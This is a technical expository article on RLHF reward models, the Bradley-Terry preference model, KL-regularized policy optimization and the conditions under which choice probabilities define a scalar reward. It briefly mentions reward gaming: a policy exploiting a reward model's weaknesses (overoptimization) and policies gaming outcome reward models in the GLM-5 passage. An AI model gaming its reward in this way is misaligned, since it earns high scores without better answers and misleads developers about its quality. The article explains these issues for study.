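# Reward models as a proxy for human preference, and the scalar reward assumption

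## Reward models and the assumption they rest on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use as a measure of how good the response is. They use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Developers need a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. People can recognise these qualities, so developers try to turn many thousands of human judgments into a score that a training program can compute whenever needed.

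People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that would account for their picks. This assumes that each response has a hidden scalar reward, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people choose one response over the other.

### From two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), illustrates the method with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which gives one comparison in which response $y_1$ (GPT-4's) is better than response $y_2$ (Flan-T5-XXL's) for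 prompt $x$.

The classic pipeline has three steps, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes in detail. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Second, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Third, the language model writes responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this step the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the model it starts from is called the reference policy. For InstructGPT,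 the 2022 system that established this pipeline, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred. Contractors in the study needed three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. Comparisons also don't require each person to apply the same scale to hundreds of unrelated items, or different people to share that scale, as marks out of five do. Comparing two answers takes less skill than writing one, since someone who could not write a decent poem about an optimistic goldfish (one of Lambert's examples) can still say which of two such poems is better.

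A comparison is only relative, so the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other one. Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response, as Anthropic did with an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude. But Lambert notes that developers generally reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. They therefore have to infer the scalar reward, because annotators never supply it.

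### The Bradley-Terry formula

The standard way to infer it is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the true reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, here in the sense of the hidden scalar behind the choices. The probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

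The formula depends only on the reward gap, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that $y_1$ is chosen over $y_2$. If 88 of every 100 people would pick the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer, its true reward is 2 units higher. Fitting a reward model means adjusting a network's output $\hat r(x,y)$, the learned reward, until the probabilities it implies match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

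Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. It can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of medical advice scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better.

Gaps also add up, so the model can be tested. If people choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, both gaps are 1. The gap between $a$ and $c$ must then be 2, so people should choose $a$ over $c$ 88% of the time if the model is right.

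### Training against the score

With $\hat r$ in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as highly as it can. Liu and colleagues explain why developers hold back: a policy that drifts far from its starting point may end up exploiting the reward model's weaknesses while the answers get no better (the problem of overoptimization). The usual objective therefore charges for distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

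Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference policy. The KL weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give in the form

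$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

For a single prompt, combining the reward and the penalty into one logarithm turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

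The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the learned reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels in the rescaling. Reinforcement learning reaches this optimum only approximately, but the formula shows what the training aims for and how much depends on $\beta$. The table gives the factor by which the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-scoring response against the lower-scoring one.

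| Reward gap | Choice probability | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 55 | about 485 million |

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either response. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the two in the same proportion in which people choose them. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that more than a quarter of people would choose almost disappears. The trained model can therefore almost always produce the response that a modest majority of annotators preferred, even if the reward model fits their choices without error.

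### Three claims inside the assumption

People who defend or attack "the scalar reward assumption" often have different claims in mind, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest form of the assumption is that responses to a prompt have a ranking and that people choose the higher-ranked of two responses more often than not. Even this can fail, because a majority may choose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. When it is true, it is enough for best-of-$n$ selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. In this method, a developer draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

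A stronger claim is that a single increasing function, the link function, converts every reward gap into a choice probability. Liu and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the probability depends only on the difference in hidden rewards. Suppose people split evenly between two good essays in different styles, and 97% prefer the first essay to a copy of it with one typo added. Under this assumption, the even split means that the two essays have equal rewards, so the second essay must also be chosen over the copy 97% of the time. But real readers would surely split almost evenly between the second essay and the copy, because one typo hardly matters next to a difference of style. One number per essay can still rank the essays in this example, but it can't reproduce the choice probabilities with any link function.

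The full Bradley-Terry model adds the assumption that the link function is logistic. The choice of link function matters mainly when preferences are lopsided. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the logistic curve implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and the cumulative normal curve implies 89%. If both rates are 95%, the logistic curve implies that people choose C over A about once in 360 comparisons, and the normal curve implies about once in 2,000. Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic link by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people keep making mistakes however obvious the better option is. Under that assumption, no choice probability can exceed 0.95, and a reward gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.88.

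The middle claim matters most to anyone building a reward model. The optimal policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and those sizes are meaningful only if a common link function exists. The fitting procedure returns a score for every response whether or not such a function exists, with no automatic warning if it doesn't.

### Two gaps between the score and what people want

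The learned reward is a proxy, and it can go wrong in two places that need different remedies.

One gap is between the learned reward and the choices people would make. The comparisons are finite and noisy, and a policy in training soon writes responses unlike any the annotators saw. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds that developers train the reward model to predict choices accurately, which is a different goal from producing a good policy. He calls accuracy on reward-model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". More comparisons, a better network and fresh comparisons on the policy's current output can all narrow this gap.

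The other gap lies between the choices and what people want, and more data of the same kind does not narrow it. In the South African example, the user may have chosen GPT-4's answer because it named the right man, or because of its length or polite caveat. If annotators tend to favour long and agreeable answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour them too. Lambert lists other influences that have little to do with the quality of the text, including the layout of the screen and the way people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row.

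Another problem is that a Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one response over another, which may not reflect how much the difference matters to them. If 95% of people choose the version without a typo, the gap is 2.9, but if 60% recognize the safer of two medical answers, the gap is only 0.4. The policy objective then averages rewards as though these gaps were amounts of value. Economists usually justify such averaging with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility scale from a person's choices among gambles if those choices satisfy a few axioms. Lambert claims in a lecture that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. That may be too harsh a test for a statistical approximation, and in his textbook he calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. But even a perfectly consistent annotator would not provide the choices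 the theorem requires, because annotators compare definite responses rather than choosing among gambles.

### From psychology to language models

The idea is much older than the networks. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two items by forming a noisy impression of each on a hidden scale and choosing the higher one, which leads to the normal link function. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same form from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on which other options are available. The Elo rating system in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

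Christiano and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and people compared clips of them one to two seconds long. A clip's reward was the sum of the learned rewards at each moment in it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, in work that Lambert credits with establishing much of today's vocabulary. Later work applied it to summarisation, then to InstructGPT and, at the end of 2022, to ChatGPT.

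### Where scalar reward models are still in use

Since late 2024, much of the growth in reinforcement learning for language models has come from verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Such a reward is also a single number, but it involves no theory of human choice. Reward models are still used for tasks that no program can check. According to Lambert, the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) still describes a reward model trained on Bradley-Terry-style pairs as the typical basis for alignment, though the examples it cites for this claim are from 2022. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their full training recipes, so it is unclear from public sources how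 much they rely on reward models.

Open training recipes use the reward model alongside other signals. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the large model of that name, combines fixed rules, outcome reward models, and generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. The developers found that outcome reward models gave steady signals and took little compute but were easier for the policy to game, while generative ones were harder to game but gave noisier scores. "Outcome reward model" is a loose term, often used for a network that predicts whether an answer is correct, so the recipe is better evidence that developers want learned scorers than that they favor Bradley-Terry models.

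The sharpest criticism of scalar rewards comes from advocates of rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls scalar rewards structurally inadequate because one score merges qualities that a developer may want to keep apart. But a rubric does not by itself remove the scalar. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a judge assesses each criterion and the results are then combined into one scalar reward. Someone still has to decide how much courtesy offsets a factual error, but they set that weight openly, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model learns it from annotators' choices.

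## When choice probabilities determine a scalar reward

For a fixed prompt, let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that response $a$ is chosen over response $b$, so that $p(b,a) = 1 - p(a,b)$. A developer could estimate these probabilities by repeating each comparison many times. Nobody can measure the reward directly, so a scalar reward is justified only if the choice probabilities satisfy certain conditions. Bradley-Terry rewards exist if and only if the probabilities satisfy one equation. Weaker conditions are enough for rewards under some other link function, or for a ranking without reward values.

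### Noisy impressions

The usual reason to expect such a structure is a story about noise. A person comparing two responses forms an impression of each, $U_a = r_a + \varepsilon_a$ and $U_b = r_b + \varepsilon_b$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. Thurstone took the errors to be Gaussian. If they are independent with standard deviation $s$, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and

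$$p(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of an error below $u$ is $\exp(-e^{-u})$. Write $A = e^{r_a}$ and $B = e^{r_b}$. The impression of $a$ then falls below $u$ with probability $\exp(-Ae^{-u})$, and differentiating gives its density. Response $a$ wins when its impression lands at some $u$ and the impression of $b$ falls below it:

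$$p(a,b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} A e^{-u} e^{-Ae^{-u}}\, e^{-Be^{-u}}\,du = \int_0^\infty A e^{-(A+B)t}\,dt = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

The second step substitutes $t = e^{-u}$. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces one justification for Gumbel-distributed errors to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 treated an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the person averages the stimuli, the errors tend towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, they tend towards an extreme-value distribution, often the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Exponentially distributed impressions also lead to Bradley-Terry, so a good logistic fit would not reveal which kind of noise produced it. Some of the routes in the paper involve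 no hidden scores. For example, among all models that match each item's actual number of wins, Bradley-Terry has the highest entropy, meaning roughly that it adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes it a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

The noise can also represent differences between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each annotator has a fixed bias about each response and always makes the same choice between the same two responses, so the only randomness is in which annotator is asked. The algebra is unchanged, but assuming that the noise is independent across responses becomes a much stronger claim, because an annotator's fondness for one terse answer would have to carry no information about what she thinks of another.

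### What the two curves predict

Both models predict the third choice probability from the other two. If those two are both 0.95, the logistic model multiplies their odds of 19 to 1, which gives odds of 361 to 1 for the third pair. The normal model adds their distances from an even split, 1.645 standard deviations each, which puts the third pair 3.29 standard deviations away.

| $p(a,b)$ and $p(b,c)$ | $p(a,c)$, logistic | $p(a,c)$, normal |
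|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.9995 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999998 |

The logistic and normal curves give similar predictions in the middle of the range, as a data set in Cattelan (2012), *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, shows. Students in Vienna compared foreign universities in pairs and chose where they would rather spend a semester. Counting each "no preference" as half a choice for each university, 66% chose London over Paris and 72% chose Paris over Stockholm. The logistic curve predicts from these two figures that 83% would choose London over Stockholm, and the normal curve predicts 84%. The observed figure was 86%.

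When one response almost always beats another, the size of the reward gap depends on which curve converts choice probabilities into rewards. On the logistic scale, a response that wins 99.95% of its comparisons with a rival has 7.6 times the lead of one that wins 73%. On the normal scale, it has 5.4 times the lead. Telling the two curves apart takes a lot of data because they differ mainly in the probabilities they give to rare upsets. The difference still affects a policy trained against the learned reward, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the gap.

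### From a ranking to a logistic scale

The noise models give sufficient conditions for a scalar reward. One can also start from the choice probabilities and check which conditions they satisfy. Each condition in the table is stronger than the one above it.

| Condition | Requirement | Probabilities that meet it but fail the next |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If $p(a,b) \ge \tfrac12$ and $p(b,c) \ge \tfrac12$, then $p(a,c) \ge \tfrac12$ | $p(a,b)=0.50$, $p(b,c)=0.97$, $p(a,c)=0.51$ |
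| Strong stochastic transitivity | In the same case, $p(a,c) \ge \max\{p(a,b),\,p(b,c)\}$ | The four cars below |
| Quadruple condition | If $p(a,b) \ge p(c,d)$, then $p(a,c) \ge p(b,d)$ | $p(a,b)=0.84$, $p(b,c)=0.84$, $p(a,c)=0.98$ |
| Product rule | $p(a,b)\,p(b,c)\,p(c,a) = p(b,a)\,p(c,b)\,p(a,c)$ | Last condition; 0.80, 0.80 and 0.94 satisfy it, up to rounding |

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cyclic majority preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes it as the weakest condition that guarantees compatibility with an overall ordering. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) presents a cycle of three responses as the canonical violation of Bradley-Terry. But a scalar reward can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. The probabilities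 in the first row describe the two essays from the previous section, where $b$ is the first essay, $c$ is the same essay with a typo, and $a$ is the second essay. The ranking is coherent, but no link function fits, because the tie between $a$ and $b$ would force their rewards to be equal, and both would then have to beat $c$ with the same probability.

Strong stochastic transitivity excludes the essays, because 0.51 is far below 0.97. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) state the condition another way: if $a$ ranks above $b$, then $a$ beats any third item at least as often as $b$ does. They also show that under this condition a statistician can in principle estimate the whole table of probabilities nearly as fast as under Bradley-Terry, whereas under the weak condition the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption.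 The error is also that bad under moderate stochastic transitivity, which *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) lists between the two. The essays satisfy this intermediate condition, which requires only that $p(a,c)$ be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

The quadruple condition adds the idea that the sizes of reward gaps can be compared across pairs. If a link function exists, $p(a,b) \ge p(c,d)$ means $r_a - r_b \ge r_c - r_d$. Rearranging gives $r_a - r_c \ge r_b - r_d$, so $p(a,c) \ge p(b,d)$. Shah et al. give an example with four cars that violates this condition. The cars' fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort also decreases from car 1 to car 4. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort. The table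 gives the probability of choosing the row's car over the column's. The 0.70 is what a logistic rule for comfort implies, given the other entries.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Car 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Car 3 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Car 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

The numbers never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. But buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more reliably than car 3 to car 4 (0.75 against 0.625). Under any link-function model, they would then prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 to car 4, but they don't (0.875 against 1.00). The violation would remain if the probabilities of 1.00 were 0.99. An annotator who rejects any answer with a glaring factual error, and otherwise judges by style, could produce the same pattern.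 More data would not make a link-function model fit. Shah and his co-authors prove that for any number of items from four upwards, some tables that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity are at least a fixed average distance from every such model.

The quadruple condition is necessary for a link function to exist. For a finite set of responses it isn't always sufficient, because rearranging longer sums of gaps produces further conditions of the same type. In any particular case, a linear program can determine whether there are scores whose gaps have the same order as the probabilities.

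### Why the product rule is exactly enough

The last row of the table uses three independent comparisons, one for each pair in a trio. They can form a cycle in two ways: $a$ over $b$ over $c$ over $a$, or the reverse. The product rule requires both cycles to be equally likely. If every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, Bradley-Terry rewards exist if and only if the rule holds for every trio.

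One direction is short. Dividing one side of the rule by the other gives

$$\frac{p(a,b)}{p(b,a)}\cdot\frac{p(b,c)}{p(c,b)}\cdot\frac{p(c,a)}{p(a,c)} = 1.$$

Under Bradley-Terry these odds are $e^{r_a-r_b}$, $e^{r_b-r_c}$ and $e^{r_c-r_a}$. The exponents sum to zero, so the product is 1.

For the other direction, pick any response $o$ as a reference point and define the reward of each response $y$ as its log-odds against $o$:

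$$r_y = \log\frac{p(y,o)}{p(o,y)}, \qquad r_o = 0.$$

These are finite numbers because no probability is 0 or 1. Now take any two other responses $y$ and $z$, apply the product rule to the trio $y, z, o$, and take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(z,y)} = \log\frac{p(y,o)}{p(o,y)} - \log\frac{p(z,o)}{p(o,z)} = r_y - r_z.$$

The log-odds of every pair equal the gap between two rewards, which is the Bradley-Terry model. $\blacksquare$

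Under Bradley-Terry, ten responses have 45 choice probabilities but only nine free reward gaps, so the product rule imposes 36 independent equations on the probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model* uses the combinatorial Hodge decomposition to split a table of pairwise advantages into score differences, which Bradley-Terry keeps, and a cyclic part, which it leaves out.

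In the 0.84 example, the two circles have unequal probabilities, 0.014 and 0.025, so the logistic link cannot fit, though a normal link can. The essay probabilities are much further from fitting the logistic. If a developer collects equal, large numbers of comparisons for each pair and fits Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood, the fit reproduces each essay's total wins, as Hamilton and his co-authors show it must, but it gets every pair wrong. It gives the first essay a 67% chance of beating the second, though readers split evenly. It also gives the first essay an 80% chance against its damaged copy instead of 97%, and the second essay a 67% chance against that copy instead of 51%. The first essay gets a higher reward than the second mainly because annotators also compared it with its damaged copy.

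### Hidden scores alone do not give transitivity

Economists call any model with a random impression for each option a random utility model. In the general form, the errors can have any joint distribution. Each draw of the errors ranks all the responses, and the person picks the higher-ranked of the two being compared. The model therefore predicts choices in the same way as a probability distribution over rankings. Such distributions can produce cyclic majorities. If the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$ each occur a third of the time, then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 2/3. The three rankings may come from three groups of people or from one person in three different moods.

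In that example every response has the same distribution of impressions, and the errors are dependent. Independent errors can also produce a cycle if their distributions differ. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use the Efron dice to show it:

| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | B, with probability 2/3 |
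| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | C, with probability 2/3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | D, with probability 2/3 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | A, with probability 2/3 |

If the errors are both independent and identically distributed, the difference between two errors has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. Makhijani and Ugander use this to prove weak stochastic transitivity. The same observation gives more than they claim: the cumulative distribution of that difference serves as one link function for all pairs, so strong stochastic transitivity follows too. (Errors with the same correlation between every two responses would also work.)

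The literature sometimes blurs these distinctions. For instance, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) treats stochastic transitivity as a fundamental axiom for parametric models of comparisons. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but the dice violate stochastic transitivity even though they are a coherent model with a random score for every option.

The Bradley-Terry formula gets the quality gap between the essays wrong because a reader's errors in judging them are correlated. Suppose the two originals are equally good, the noise in judging each essay has a standard deviation of 1, and the typo lowers quality by 0.05. With independent Gaussian noise, the second essay beats the copy 51% of the time. But the first essay and its copy are nearly the same text, so a reader who overrates one overrates the other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.99965, the original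 beats the copy 97% of the time. A true scalar quality exists in this case, and the two differ by only 0.05, but the formula converts 97% into a gap of 3.5 because it treats all consistency as the result of a difference in quality.

Some recent reward models drop the assumption of identical noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives every response its own probability distribution over a finite scale of ratings and treats Bradley-Terry as the special case of Gumbel distributions with a fixed shape. With seven or more ratings, such a model could represent the Efron dice exactly. It still assumes that the scores are independent, so there are some choice probabilities it cannot fit with any distributions. For example, let the second essay $a$ also have a copy with a typo, $d$, and suppose each original beats its own copy 97% of the time but the other essay's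 copy only 51% of the time. Both originals then score above their own copies at least 94% of the time. Whenever that happens, $a \le c$ and $b \le d$ cannot both be true, since together they would give $a \le c < b \le d < a$. So the two inequalities can hold together at most 6% of the time. But each holds 49% of the time, and they involve different responses, so under independence they would hold together 24% of the time.

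### Luce's axiom and near-duplicates

Luce reached the same formula without any noise. Write $P_S(a)$ for the probability that a person chooses $a$ from a set of options $S$, and let $T$ be a larger set that contains $S$. His choice axiom states that

$$P_S(a) = \frac{P_T(a)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

Under Luce's choice axiom, removing options from the menu leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged. If each option has weight $w_a = P_T(a)$, its probability of being chosen from the full menu $T$, then the probability of choosing $a$ from any smaller set is its share of that set's total weight. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r_a = \log w_a$. Luce argued for the axiom only in simple decisions. According to Hamilton et al., he accepted that in complex choices people may first pick a category and then an item within it, in which case the categories would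 affect the result.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example about records. A listener can choose from a Debussy quartet and two recordings of a Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Suppose she picks the Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and has no preference between the two conductors. The weights are then 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording. With all three records on offer, the axiom implies that she picks the Debussy only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, so adding the second Beethoven recording makes her choose Beethoven more often than Debussy. Common sense suggests that she would still choose the Debussy about 60% of the time and otherwise pick between the Beethoven recordings more or less at random.

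Her pairwise choices satisfy the product rule, so the problem would never show up in comparisons of two records at a time. It matters when annotators choose from or rank longer lists. A similar problem arises in training. When the KL weight $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to write each response, the optimal policy chooses among responses by exactly Luce's formula. If one good answer has a single natural wording and another has twenty, the policy will mostly give the second answer, even if people slightly prefer the first. Real reference policies aren't uniform, but the optimal policy still weights each wording separately.

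### Utility from gambles and utility from frequencies

Lambert describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as RLHF's justification for fitting a scalar reward. The theorem concerns a person who chooses among lotteries, gambles with stated probabilities over outcomes. Suppose her preferences are complete (she can compare any two lotteries), transitive, continuous (small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference), and independent (mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which she prefers). She then acts as if she maximizes the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

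The gambles determine the sizes of the utility differences. To find the utility of a response $b$ that ranks between a better one $a$ and a worse one $c$, we set $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$, then find the probability $q$ at which a person is indifferent between $b$ for certain and a gamble that gives $a$ with probability $q$ and otherwise $c$. Then $u(b) = q$. This procedure doesn't use choice frequencies. Bradley-Terry, by contrast, infers the size of a gap from how often people choose inconsistently. A person who obeyed the theorem's axioms perfectly would choose the better of two definite responses every time, so except for ties, her choice probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and the Bradley-Terry gaps would be infinite.

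The two scales can therefore disagree. Suppose $a$ is an excellent piece of medical advice, $b$ is adequate and $c$ is dangerous, and annotators' choices imply rewards of 3, 1 and 0. They choose $a$ over $b$ 88% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, perhaps because the danger is hard to spot. A policy that always writes $b$ earns an average reward of 1, while one that writes $a$ or $c$ with equal probability earns 1.5, so reinforcement learning favors the second. With these rewards, the break-even value of $q$ is 1/3. A patient who knew what each answer would do might well require a $q$ of 0.99 before taking the gamble, and that requirement would be consistent with the annotators' choices.

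An extra assumption can connect the two. If errors of constant size disturb a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, then

$$p(a,b) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(a) - u(b)]\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the choice sharpness, which measures how decisively the person's choices follow their utilities. The reward is then $\kappa u$ plus a constant, and frequencies do reveal utility. But this is an empirical claim about how people make mistakes, and the theorem contains nothing about mistakes. Its proper place is one step later, where the policy objective averages rewards over responses and so treats a policy as a lottery.

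### What even perfect comparisons leave open

If the product rule holds, knowing every choice probability exactly determines the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not their absolute level. Cattelan points out that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. She adds that separate sets of comparisons can be placed on a common scale only if they share at least one item. In reward modelling, each prompt usually forms a separate set.

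In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through a small example in which an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine, and the engine's mileage stands in for the prompt. Rawat starts from known rewards, computes the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and then works backwards from that policy to the rewards.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
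|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap within each mileage class is unchanged, at 1.5 and 0.7. But keeping the low-mileage engine, which was originally better than keeping the high-mileage one, now has the lower score. Both sets of rewards imply the same choices.

How a real reward model's scores compare across prompts therefore depends on how its network generalizes, or on additional data. This is harmless when picking the best of several answers to one prompt. It matters if a developer wants a fixed threshold above which an answer is good enough to release, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticizes Bradley-Terry models for making such a threshold hard to set. Sun, Shen and Ton propose comparing responses to different prompts, which would put the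 scores on a common scale if annotators can make sense of the task.

The unit of reward is also a convention. Doubling both the noise and the true rewards leaves every choice probability the same. Sun and colleagues therefore absorb the size of the noise into the rewards, so one unit of learned reward means one unit of annotator noise. If a developer replaces hurried annotators with careful ones who are half as noisy, a pair that used to split 73 to 27 splits 88 to 12. The gap in learned reward rises from 1 to 2, though neither response has changed. With the KL weight left at 0.5, the factor by which the optimal policy favours the better response rises from 7.4 to 55.

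The same thing happens between prompts if some are easier to judge than others. The standard model assumes equal noise everywhere, so developers train the policy most strongly on the distinctions that annotators find easiest to see.

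## Collecting comparisons and knowing what they measure

Developers partly determine the choice probabilities that a reward model learns. They pick the annotators, write the instructions, select the pairs and design the answer form. Each of these decisions can change how often annotators choose response $a$ over response $b$.

### Who judges, and on whose behalf

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs an annotator might have. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as what the public thinks. Or they may represent the public, with some authority to decide how the system should behave. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers gave annotators the first job. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants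 who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 team instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

Screening changes the size of the reward gaps as well as their meaning. Suppose 70% of all applicants prefer a terse answer to a chatty one, but 85% of those who pass the screening do. Hiring only those who pass raises the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two answers from 0.85 to 1.73.

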